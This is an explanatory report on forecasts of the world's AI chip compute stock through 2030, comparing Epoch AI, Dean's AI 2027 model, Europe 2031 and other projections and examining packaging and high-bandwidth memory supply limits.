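# Projections of the global AI compute stock through 2030

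## What do these forecasts measure, and how large is the stock now?

The global AI compute stock is the combined computing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Nearly all are in data centers, and most are less than two years old because the industry has bought far more each year than the year before. Research groups, banks, consultancies and energy agencies publish projections of the stock, mostly to 2030. The amount of hardware limits how large a model a company can train, how many experiments its researchers can run and how many customers it can serve at once.

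Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public count of these chips. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips, and the H100 was the most widely used model in 2023 and 2024. Measuring the same hardware in gigawatts, or counting only the chips already switched on, gives a quite different number.

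### What goes into an AI chip

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-center processor built for AI. Running a neural network is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of the individual multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best-known kind. Google designs its own, the TPU (tensor processing unit), and Amazon has one called Trainium.

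The processor die, a piece of silicon, does the arithmetic. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the dies for most leading designs. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the die and supply data fast enough to keep its circuits busy. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, joins the die and memory into one working chip.

These parts come from separate production lines, and a shortage of any one of them delays the finished chip. Analysts use this constraint to estimate how many chips companies make but don't report. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how the bank Morgan Stanley estimated Amazon's 2025 output of Trainium2 chips from the share of CoWoS capacity that TSMC had set aside for them. It also notes that China's Huawei relied on imported memory and on dies from TSMC until export controls tightened.

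### Stock and flow

The stock is all AI compute in existence at a date, after subtracting retired chips. The flow is the compute that companies produce or install in one year. One identity ties them together:

stock at the end of next year = stock at the end of this year + new installations − retirements

Most of the AI compute stock at the end of 2025 was added that year, according to Epoch AI's numbers. The stock roughly tripled to about 20 million H100-equivalents, which implies that it started the year near 7 million and grew by about 13 million. That was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024.

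The stock of AI compute and the flow of new compute can grow at different rates for years. If the flow stayed constant, the stock would still grow, but by a smaller percentage each year. Writers use "AI compute growth" for both, so it is easy to make the mistake of applying the growth rate of one to the total for the other.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind these totals, counts cumulative sales and does not subtract retired chips. This makes little difference so far. All the A100s (the H100's predecessor) that Nvidia sold in 2022 add up to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, and scrapping every one would cut the end-2025 total by roughly 1 percent. Retirements will matter more by 2030, when the 13 million H100-equivalents from 2025 will be five years old, though how long AI chips last is disputed.

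### Three units that grow at different rates

Forecasts come in H100-equivalents, gigawatts or dollars.

An H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses a chip's peak speed as a number of H100s. Epoch AI divides the maximum number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. The table lists H100e values for some common chips, along with the power ratings and approximate purchase prices that Epoch AI used in January 2026. The power ratings exclude the rest of the server.

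| Chip | Speed (H100e) | Chip power (watts) | Price | Watts per H100e | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 400 | $12,000 | 1,270 | $38,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 700 | $25,000 | 700 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.53 | 1,200 | $37,000 | 475 | $14,600 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.53 | 1,400 | $43,000 | 554 | $17,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.33 | 960 | $11,700 | 412 | $5,000 |

The electricity and money needed per H100e fell from the A100 to the B200. A fleet that doubles in gigawatts therefore more than doubles in H100e, and a doubled budget buys more than twice as many H100e.

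OpenAI's fleet is the clearest example, because the company disclosed its power capacity for three years in a row. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, about a tripling each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts those figures into roughly 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e, about a quadrupling each year. Computing capacity grew faster than power because chips improved. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts that improvement at roughly 40 percent more computation per unit of energy each year.

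Dividing gigawatts of IT power by the power each installed H100 needs gives the equivalent number of H100s. IT power is what the servers and network equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other building overhead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the figure for an installed H100 at 1,453 watts, about twice the rating of the bare chip, because each GPU also needs its share of a server and a network.

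- With H100s: 1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,453 ≈ 688,000 chips, or 0.69 million H100e.
- With the GPUs in Nvidia's newer GB200 servers, at 2,090 watts and 2.53 H100e each: 1,000,000,000 ÷ 2,090 ≈ 478,000 chips, or 1.21 million H100e.

So a gigawatt powers about 75 percent more compute with the newer hardware. Epoch AI's figures give about 0.95 million H100e per gigawatt for a mix of old and new Nvidia chips like OpenAI's at the end of 2025.

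The meaning of "one gigawatt" also depends on where the power is measured. If it covers everything the site draws, including cooling, less is left for the servers. Epoch AI allows for a ratio of site power to IT power between 1.1 and 1.7, which would cut that 0.95 million to between 0.56 and 0.86 million. Published totals differ by even more. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power requirement of the world's AI hardware at over 10 GW, while Epoch AI's own figure for AI data centers in the last quarter of 2025 was about 30 GW. The two figures are consistent because the lower one is the rated power of the chips alone. Chips use about 40 percent of an AI data center's electricity, and 40 percent of 30 GW is 12 GW.

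Dollars are the least precise of the three units. The table lists chip prices, which exclude the other costs of a data center. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion, with about two-thirds spent on IT equipment and the rest on real estate and power infrastructure. If that gigawatt is IT power and is used entirely by GB200 servers, the full cost is around $34,000 per H100e, more than twice the price of the chip. Prices also depend on the buyer. The table's price for Google's TPU is very low because it is what Google pays its manufacturing partner, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin.

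Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective per year. Capital expenditure (capex) by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the very large cloud data centers, has been growing about 70 percent a year. Together, these rates imply that the compute added each year grows by a factor of about 2.2 (1.7 × 1.3). In 2025 the actual factor was 2.7. Much of the gap probably comes from timing, because chips improve in jumps. The B200 provides about 70 percent more compute per dollar spent on chips than the H100, and buyers switched to it in 2025.

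H100e counts a chip's rated computing power and leaves out memory. In the table, the B300 scores the same as the B200 but costs $6,000 more. Its extra memory justifies the higher price, because memory often limits a chip's performance when it is answering users rather than training. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, used an index that includes memory and the links between chips, and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A total in H100e may therefore be a poor guide to how much AI work the fleet can do, but H100e is still the best common measure for adding up different chips.

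### Chips sold and chips running

The estimate of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 includes all chips sold, some of which were still in crates or unfinished data halls. Epoch AI estimates the operating stock by assuming a delay between sale and installation. If installation takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, the figure falls to about 12 million.

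There is little evidence on the delay. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to "within weeks" by late that year. But Nvidia can book a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, for instance when they go to a server manufacturer first. Epoch AI's September 2026 methodology used a range of half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one, so 16 million is the better guess.

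Because the stock is growing 2.5- to 3-fold a year, each three months of delay lowers the count by a fifth or more. Projections for the end of 2030 have the same ambiguity, though it shrinks if growth slows.

The sales count is an estimate, since chip companies seldom publish unit numbers. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI divides revenue by estimated prices. It estimates Google's count from the revenue of Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, and takes Huawei's from outside analysts. For most individual chips, the high end of the resulting range is about twice the low end. Nvidia accounts for over 13 million of the 20 million, and its numbers are the most reliable, which reduces the uncertainty in the total.

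The estimates for Amazon are the weakest and may have been far too high. The original documentation put Trainium2 shipments at 2 to 3 million chips by the end of 2025, on the assumption that two big campuses with 1.3 million chips held about half of them. Amazon later disclosed that it had deployed a total of 1.4 million by early 2026. Undelivered or uninstalled chips could explain part of the difference. Even if they explain none of it, lowering the estimate from its midpoint of 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million would remove only about 0.7 million H100e, under 4 percent of the world total.

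### How fast the stock is growing

Epoch AI estimates that total available computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. However, the regression behind this estimate uses the compute sold in each quarter, so it measures growth in sales rather than in the total stock.

Growth in quarterly additions has since slowed. In an update of 29 October 2026, Epoch AI found that additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 they grew at a rate of roughly 6 times a year, as buyers rushed for H100s after the release of ChatGPT. The 3.3 average includes that one-off surge, which makes it a bad number to extrapolate. Over five years, growth of 3.3 times a year compounds to about 390 times, while 2.5 times a year compounds to about 98 times.

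It is unclear whether the slowdown is continuing. Epoch AI sees some signs of further deceleration since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They could also reflect a lull between product generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its next chip, Rubin, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. There was no such lull in shipments of Google's TPUs. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice the previous quarter's amount, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was about 0.8 million, so these shipments too grew about 2.5-fold in a year.

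The identity gives a rough estimate of the current stock. If annual additions grow 2.5-fold from 13 million H100e in 2025, they will be about 33 million in 2026, and cumulative sales will reach some 53 million by the end of December. Assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and operation, a little over 40 million of that would be running. These figures are extrapolated from the end-2025 total, and a slow Rubin launch would lower them. The stock would grow about 2.7-fold in 2026, faster than annual additions, because it started the year small relative to the year's purchases. The gap between the two growth rates narrows as the stock gets bigger.

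### From the present stock to 2030

Forecasters estimate the 2030 compute stock from chip supply, spending or power. Supply-based forecasts estimate how many dies, memory stacks and packages factories can make, and multiply by the speed of the chips. Spending-based forecasts divide the capex that companies have announced or can afford by the cost of a unit of compute. Power-based forecasts take the gigawatts that utilities and builders can connect and multiply them by an assumed number of H100e per gigawatt. A chip must be made, paid for and connected to power before it joins the operating stock, so where the three methods disagree, the lowest estimate should set the limit, provided the conversions are right.

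## How large do research groups expect the stock to be by 2030?

The main public forecasts imply an AI compute stock of roughly 0.6 to 1.3 billion H100e by the end of 2030, or 30 to 65 times the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. This range depends on converting forecasts to H100e and extending them to 2030, because few research groups publish a 2030 total in that unit. The most detailed model stops in 2027, the later forecasts that build on it are in gigawatts, and Epoch AI's 2024 figure of 100 million covers only the chips that one company could use for one training run.

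### Dean's production model

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) modelled chip supply for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the model, the stock grows about 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. This rate is the product of 1.35x annual growth in chip efficiency and 1.65x annual growth in chip production.

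Efficiency here means processing speed per unit of silicon area, not energy efficiency. Production means the total area of AI silicon made in a year, measured in H100-sized pieces. Dean separates the two because part of the speed gain in Nvidia's new chips comes from their larger size. In the model, Nvidia's Rubin GPU runs at six times the speed of an H100 with about 2.4 times the silicon. Speed per unit of area therefore rises 2.5x in three years, which matches the 1.35x a year that Epoch AI found in past chips.

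Dean's H100e is close enough to Epoch AI's to compare the totals directly. Dean multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, which gives the same ratios as Epoch AI's measure for 8-bit work. Dean's model excludes chips less than about a quarter as efficient as an H100.

| Dean's forecast, April 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
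| Speed per unit of area, new chips (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area made in the year (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Flow: compute made in the year (million H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock: compute available at year-end (million H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Data-center power for the stock (GW) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

The flow is the product of the first two rows. In 2027, for example, 25 million H100-sized chips with 2.4 times the H100's speed per area equal 60 million H100e. The stock grows by that flow each year, apart from small gaps in 2024 to 2026 that could come from rounding or retired chips.

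Dean based the 1.65x on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the two inputs expected to be scarcest. Both had expanded about 2.5x in 2024. TSMC then planned to expand packaging 1.6x a year through 2026, and SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, projected 1.6x growth in demand. Dean expected both inputs to grow faster than that and assumed that raw capacity would double every year. Dean then divided by 1.2 because each generation of chips is harder to make. Packaging is moving towards stacking dies on top of one another, and memory stacks are going from 8 layers to 12 and then 16. This gives 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67, which Dean reports as 1.65. The two adjustments almost cancel, so the final rate is close to the suppliers' 1.6x figures.

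The doubling is a judgement call, and the result is sensitive to it. If suppliers only met their 1.6x plans and the same 1.2x penalty applied, production would grow 1.33x a year, and the stock at the end of 2027 would be about 63 million H100e instead of 100 million. If capacity doubled and no penalty applied, the stock would be about 157 million.

Readers who find the AI 2027 scenario far-fetched can still use the hardware forecast, because only the 2027 efficiency figure relies on the scenario's predictions about AI itself. Dean raised that figure from 2.2 to 2.4 on the assumption that leading AI companies would by then be automating the design of specialised chips, which adds about 5 million H100e.

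Dean expected a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC prints the dies, to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25x a year after 2027. If efficiency keeps growing 1.35x a year, annual output would grow about 1.7x a year, from 60 million H100e in 2027 to about 290 million in 2030. The stock at the end of 2030 would then be about 660 million H100e, before retirements. Without the wafer shortage, it would be about 1.2 billion. If the shortage came on schedule but packaging and memory had only met their 1.6x plans before it, the stock would be about 335 million. The wafer limit, which Dean covers in a single sentence, therefore affects the 2030 estimate nearly as much as the doubling does.

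### The forecasts in gigawatts

The AI Futures Project has also produced totals for 2030, published partly by another group. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026) accompanies a scenario by Daan Juijn, Stan van Baarsen and six others about Europe's position in AI. The 11 June 2026 version projects that the world's AI compute will grow from about 30 GW (overhead included) at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. Annual growth was 3.4x historically, is about 2.2x now, and slows to 1.25x by 2031 in the forecast.

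According to Europe 2031, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 work projected a stock of 435 GW by 2030. The newer total is lower mainly because the group expects a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest chip layers.

An earlier draft of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* explains where the 370 GW comes from. Europe 2031 took the AI Futures Project's newer forecast of 300 GW by 2030 and extended it by one year with a logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens. The result was 373 GW, an increase of only 24% in 2031. Because Europe 2031's global total is derived from the AI Futures Project's, their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

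Europe 2031 quoted the 300 GW figure before the AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. Dean is one of the scenario's authors. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) gave no total for the compute stock when they announced it. They call the scenario, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, a recommendation and not a prediction. Any compute path taken from it would therefore need to be treated with caution as a forecast.

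The older figure of 435 GW is hard to reconcile with Dean's written forecast. In the table, the stock grows by 33 GW in 2027. If yearly additions in gigawatts then grew 1.25x a year, the same rate as chip area, the total at the end of 2030 would be about 220 GW. To reach 435 GW, they would have to grow about 1.8x a year. Either the AI Futures Project's spreadsheet used a later or milder wafer shortage than the text, or it used chips that draw far more power per unit of area.

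Dean's gigawatts also look too low for the amount of compute. In the model, each H100e uses 750 watts of data-center power in 2025, but a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 servers needs about 826 watts per H100e before any cooling. Dean's figures for the end of 2025 are 18 million H100e and 15 GW, while Epoch AI estimates 20 million and 30 GW. If the old forecast of 435 GW uses Dean's ratio and the new forecast of 300 GW starts from Epoch AI's 30 GW, each gigawatt represents more compute in the old forecast. The cut in expected compute could then be a good deal larger than the one-third cut in gigawatts.

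The 300 GW figure depends most on when growth slows. Going from 30 GW to 300 GW in five years takes average growth of about 1.6x a year. Growth will almost certainly slow before 2030, because five years at the current 2.2x would bring the total above 1,500 GW, more than all the power plants in the United States can generate (around 1,200 GW in 2024, according to Epoch AI). If growth stays at 2.2x through 2026 and then falls to 1.46x, the total reaches 300 GW in 2030. One more year at 2.2x before the drop would raise the 2030 total to about 450 GW.

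### Epoch AI's projections from 2024 and 2025

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether the computing power used to train the largest AI models could keep growing 4x a year until 2030. Its median estimate was that chip supply could allow 100 million H100e for one training run, with a range of 20 to 400 million. This estimate covers only the part of the world's stock that one developer could own and set aside for one model.

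Epoch AI reached it in steps:

- Production of GPU dies grows 30 to 100 percent a year, the range of recent and planned expansions in packaging and memory.
- TSMC and its rivals make 10 to 37 million leading-edge wafers in total by 2030, and about 20 percent of them go to data-center GPUs.
- One developer holds 10 to 40 percent of the resulting chips.
- That developer can use about 80 percent of its chips for training.

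The 80 percent figure is based on a rule of thumb that a developer should spend about as much compute running a model for users as training it. If each year's training run is four times the size of the last, the new run takes four units of compute for every one used to run the previous model.

The total stock that Epoch AI had in mind can be calculated from the number of chips one developer uses for training. A developer that has 20 percent of the world's chips and uses 80 percent of them for training is using 16 percent of the stock. If that 16 percent is 100 million H100e, the whole stock is about 625 million. With the same 80 percent used for training, the stock would be 1.25 billion if the developer had 10 percent of the world's chips, and about 310 million if it had 40 percent.

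Most of the uncertainty in the original range comes from production growth. Over six years, annual output would grow about 5-fold at 30 percent a year and 64-fold at 100 percent a year. Epoch AI also tested an extreme case in which TSMC gave all its most advanced production lines to GPUs from 2024 on, which raised the available compute about tenfold.

Epoch AI expected electricity to run short before chips did, so it did not predict that anyone would train a model on 100 million H100e. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations was likely to be feasible. That would need almost 20 million H100e, about as much as manufacturers had sold in total by the end of 2025.

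A year later, in September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projected the whole stock. It concluded that the installed capacity of leading AI chips would probably keep growing 2.3x a year. Starting from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, this gives about 1.3 billion at the end of 2030. Epoch AI extrapolated this rate from a trend, assuming that recent growth continues unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. It thought the most credible causes of a change in the trend were a shift in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy, which would slow growth, and AI that automates much of its own research, which would speed it up.

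The projected stock for 2030 is very sensitive to the assumed growth rate because growth compounds over five years. At 2.1x a year, the stock would reach about 0.8 billion H100e, and at 2.5x it would reach almost 2 billion.

*AI in 2030* also has evidence on the shares that Epoch AI had to guess in 2024. The largest training runs were using about 2.5 percent of the world's installed capacity, well below 16 percent. If Epoch AI's trends continued, with training compute growing 4x a year and capacity 2.3x, and runs took no longer than they do now, a single run would occupy about 40 percent of the world's chips by 2030. So the 2024 method may still give a reasonable answer for 2030, even though its shares were far from current practice.

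Epoch AI's newer work focuses on counting chips. In late 2026, Epoch AI published growth rates of 2.5x and 2.6x a year. Both are above the 2.3x in the 2025 projection, so that projection already allows for a modest slowdown. If yearly additions kept growing 2.5x from their 2025 level, cumulative sales would reach about 2.1 billion H100e by the end of 2030. That would require five years without any of the shortages that Dean and Europe 2031 forecast.

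### How many chips the industry might make in 2030

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated a flow: 7.4 to 144 million AI chips made per year in 2030. They wanted to know whether the industry could supply the largest supercomputer of that year, which on past trends would need 2 million chips. They took Epoch AI's 2024 growth range and applied it for five years to a low and a high estimate of present output:

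- Low: 2 million × 1.3⁵ ≈ 7.4 million chips
- High: 4.5 million × 2⁵ = 144 million chips

The top of the range is about 19 times the bottom. The difference in growth rates accounts for a factor of 8.6, and the difference in starting points accounts for a factor of 2.25.

The high starting point of 4.5 million appears to be a mistake, because the source note gives that number as the upper estimate of Nvidia's H100 production in 2023 and 2024 combined. The upper estimate for 2024 alone is 4 million, which would give 128 million chips in 2030. Later data from Epoch AI's sales database narrow the range further. Its quarterly estimates add up to about 2.7 million H100s and H200s (a version with more memory) in 2024, and growth of 30 to 100 percent a year from there would give 10 to 85 million chips in 2030.

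The 10 to 85 million chips a year would be of whatever speed is normal in 2030, so the count in H100e would be much higher. If the trends that Pilz and colleagues measured continue, the leading supercomputer of June 2030 would have 2 million chips equal to 20 million H100s, or ten H100e per chip. At that speed, a year's chips would equal 100 to 850 million H100e. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the leading supercomputers use better chips than the average buyer does. Extending Dean's rates to 2030 gives 290 million H100e a year, which is well inside this range.

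### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Date | Unit | Stock or flow | Method | Result and range | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Aug 2024 | H100e | Part of the stock, for one training run | Chip supply, then one developer's share | 100 million by 2030 (20–400 million) | Growth in packaging and memory |
| Dean | Apr 2025 | H100e | Stock | Chip area × speed per area | 100 million at end of 2027; no range | Doubling of packaging and memory capacity |
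| AI Futures Project, quoted by Europe 2031 | Apr 2025 | GW | Stock | Chip supply | 435 GW by 2030; no range quoted | Date of the wafer shortage |
| Pilz and colleagues | Apr 2025 | Chips | Flow | Present output × growth range | 7.4–144 million a year in 2030 | Growth in chip production |
| Epoch AI | Sept 2025 | Growth rate | Stock | Trend extrapolation | 2.3x a year to 2030; no total | The rate itself |
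| AI Futures Project update, quoted by Europe 2031 | 2026 | GW, with overhead | Stock | Chip supply | 300 GW by 2030; no range quoted | Timing of the slowdown |
| Europe 2031 | June 2026 | GW, with overhead | Stock | One-year extension of the update | About 370 GW in 2031; no range | Timing of the slowdown |

Converting the 300 GW to H100e requires a guess about energy efficiency. The end-2025 estimates of 20 million H100e sold and 30 GW of data-center capacity imply about 0.67 million H100e per gigawatt, including overhead. Epoch AI found in 2024 that GPU speed per watt had grown 1.28x a year since 2010, and its more recent estimate is about 1.4x. Five years at the slower rate would raise the figure to about 2.3 million H100e per gigawatt, so 300 GW would hold roughly 690 million. At the faster rate, it would hold about 1.1 billion.

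The AI Futures Project's figure of 300 GW is compatible with Epoch AI's 1.3 billion H100e if efficiency improves by about 1.45x a year. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that compute would grow 2.3x a year and AI's energy demand 1.6x, which implies nearly the same rate of improvement. If efficiency returns to its slower long-run rate, either the stock will be smaller than 1.3 billion H100e or it will need more than 300 GW.

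The central figures for the end of 2030, in H100e, are about 625 million (implied by Epoch AI's 2024 median), 660 million (extrapolated from Dean's rates), 690 million to 1.1 billion (the AI Futures Project update) and 1.3 billion (extrapolated from Epoch AI's 2025 growth rate). The highest is about twice the lowest, a small difference for a stock that roughly tripled in 2025.

The forecasters borrowed from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Dean used Epoch AI's figure for growth in chip efficiency, and Pilz and colleagues used its figure for growth in production. Europe 2031 took its global total from the AI Futures Project. The two supply models, Epoch AI's from 2024 and Dean's from 2025, both relied on TSMC's plan to expand packaging by about 60 percent a year and SK Hynix's projection that demand for high-bandwidth memory would grow 60 percent a year. If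 packaging and memory grow much faster or slower than that, both models will be wrong in the same direction. TSMC's plan ran only through 2026, so both models extrapolated for the rest of the decade.

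## How fast can packaging and memory supply grow?

TSMC has increased its advanced packaging capacity by nearly 1.9x a year since the end of 2024, and the latest plans would double it between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, or about 1.4x a year. If that slower pace held to 2030, there would be enough packaging for an AI compute stock of about 1 billion H100e, near the middle of the research groups' forecasts. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the tighter limit, and one of its three main makers expects the shortage to last until 2030.

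### From packaging wafers to H100e

Analysts quote CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. These wafers carry interposers, thin layers of silicon wiring on which processor dies and memory stacks sit side by side. Each interposer becomes one package, the finished chip. TSMC prints the processor dies on separate wafers.

Here is the conversion for 10,000 wafers a month, all used for Nvidia's B300:

1. **Wafers:** 10,000 a month is 120,000 a year.
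2. **Packages per wafer:** Epoch AI estimates the size of an interposer by laying out the parts that sit on it, with 11 × 11 mm for each memory stack. The B300 has two dies, each close to 26 × 33 mm (the most that a lithography machine can print in one exposure), and four memory stacks on either side. That makes a rectangle of roughly 52 × 55 mm. A 300 mm wafer has room for 16 of them, so the lines can start 1.92 million packages.
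3. **Yield:** TSMC's packaging yields are above 98 percent, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. That leaves 1.88 million working chips.
4. **Memory:** Each B300 has 288 GB of HBM, and a failed package ruins its memory too. The lines therefore need 1.92 million × 288 GB, or about 553 million GB. If memory makers deliver less, output falls in proportion.
5. **Speed:** At 2.53 H100e each, the chips add up to about 4.8 million H100e a year.

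A wafer of B300s provides about 40 H100e, which is too high a figure for the industry as a whole. TSMC had capacity for about 640,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, enough for 25 million H100e of B300s. Chip companies actually sold about 13 million H100e that year, or 20 per wafer. Much of the output was older or slower chips. Nvidia also reportedly had around 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of the year, and it had written off 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a slower model made for China that US export rules blocked it from selling. A forecast should therefore start from 20 H100e per wafer and raise the figure as faster chips take over.

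### Which components were scarce in 2025

Epoch AI has estimated how much of the world's supply of each component went into AI chips. It took its sales estimates for the four largest US designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, and moved each sale back some weeks to when the factories used the parts. It then added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. Using a bill of materials that listed each chip's die sizes, memory and yields, it converted these volumes into wafers and dollars of memory, and divided the results by estimated world supply.

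Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation. It drew each input at random from a plausible range, calculated the shares, and repeated the process many times to get a median and a 90 percent interval.

Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity and of HBM (by value) in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies. A more detailed quarterly version of the model, with different assumptions about timing and inventory, gives 87 percent for CoWoS, 90 percent for HBM and 10 percent for logic dies.

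AI chips used a low share of TSMC's logic wafers because makers of phones, PCs and network equipment were using most of them, not because production lines were idle. AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding those buyers. They had much less to gain from outbidding others for packaging or HBM, because AI chips already used most of the supply.

The quarterly figures show the shortage moving from packaging to memory. The four designers used 98 to 99 percent of CoWoS capacity around the start of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and the designers' share fell to about 85 percent for the rest of the year. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025, partly because the US restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, after Chinese companies had bought large stockpiles.

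Epoch AI's packaging estimates are only as reliable as its capacity figures, which come from analysts because TSMC doesn't publish any. The 15 percent of CoWoS capacity in late 2025 that the estimates don't account for could be idle lines, chips from other designers, or an error in the total. The wafer counts agree well with outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. The gap is wider for Google's chips in 2025, where Epoch AI has 81,000 wafers and JP Morgan has 96,000, although JP Morgan's figure may include chips for other companies.

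### Packaging plans for 2026 to 2028

Epoch AI used CoWoS capacities of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2026, 90,000 to 110,000, now looks too low. According to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese summary of a July report by the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, equipment makers expected TSMC to pass 130,000 by then, rather than the 110,000 originally planned. They put the target for 2027 at about 200,000 and regarded it as a minimum. Optimists expected 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year.

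The only figure for 2028, 260,000, comes from *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), in which the newsletter AsiaAI.FYI relayed a Taiwanese news report. If the optimistic forecasts for 2027 are right, TSMC would reach that level a year earlier.

The table converts these plans into H100e using the average of capacity at the start and end of each year. The 2025 figure of 20 H100e per wafer grows 1.35x a year, the rate at which Dean expects chips to gain speed per unit of silicon.

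| Year | Capacity at year-end (wafers a month) | Wafers in the year | H100e per wafer | Flow that packaging allows (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 70,000 | 640,000 | 20 | 13 |
| 2026 | 130,000 | 1.2 million | 27 | 33 |
| 2027 | 200,000 | 2.0 million | 37 | 73 |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 2.8 million | 50 | 138 |

The result for 2026 matches an extrapolation of the recent 2.5x growth in annual additions. Growth then slows to about 2.2x in 2027 and 1.9x in 2028. Cumulative sales would reach about 126 million H100e by the end of 2027, somewhat more than the 100 million in Dean's forecast. Dean assumed that packaging capacity would double every year, which it has nearly done so far.

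Extending the table to 2030 with wafers growing 1.4x a year, the average rate planned for 2027 and 2028, gives the 1 billion H100e. Reported plans end in 2028, so the last two years are extrapolated. Packaging has also grown faster than the 1.6x a year that TSMC planned in 2024.

### Why packaging can grow faster than chip fabs

Packaging lines don't need the most advanced lithography machines because the wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the circuits on a processor die. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that suppliers take at least seven to nine months to deliver packaging equipment. A new chip fab takes longer. TSMC announced an additional 3 nm fab in October 2026 and plans to start volume production there in the first half of 2028, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*.

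Packaging is also cheaper to expand. TSMC planned capital spending of $60 to $64 billion for 2026, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Advanced chip production gets 70 to 80 percent of this, while packaging, testing, mask making and other items share 10 to 20 percent. TSMC is nearly doubling CoWoS capacity in a year when it plans to spend at most $13 billion on that whole category.

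Buyers can easily afford more packaging. Epoch AI estimates the price of packaging a wafer of Nvidia's current type at $17,000, or about $1,100 per B300, a chip that sells for around $43,000. TSMC was considering a 20 percent increase, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, which would add only about $200 per chip.

Other companies could add to TSMC's capacity. 赵 reported in *量产与动工同月落地、十年长约锁定北美* that TSMC has signed a ten-year agreement to use Amkor, a US contractor, for packaging. Nvidia and the cloud companies are also turning to Amkor and to UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, according to AsiaAI.FYI.

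Intel has an alternative, EMIB, which connects the dies through small silicon bridges instead of one large interposer. In *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025), the market research firm TrendForce expected some custom chips to move to EMIB because their packages were getting bigger. But a TrendForce forecast carried by I-Connect007 in September 2026 was that TSMC's CoWoS-L, the version Nvidia uses for the B300, would remain the mainstream choice through 2028. These reports give no wafer volumes for TSMC's rivals, so the table leaves them out and its figures may be too low.

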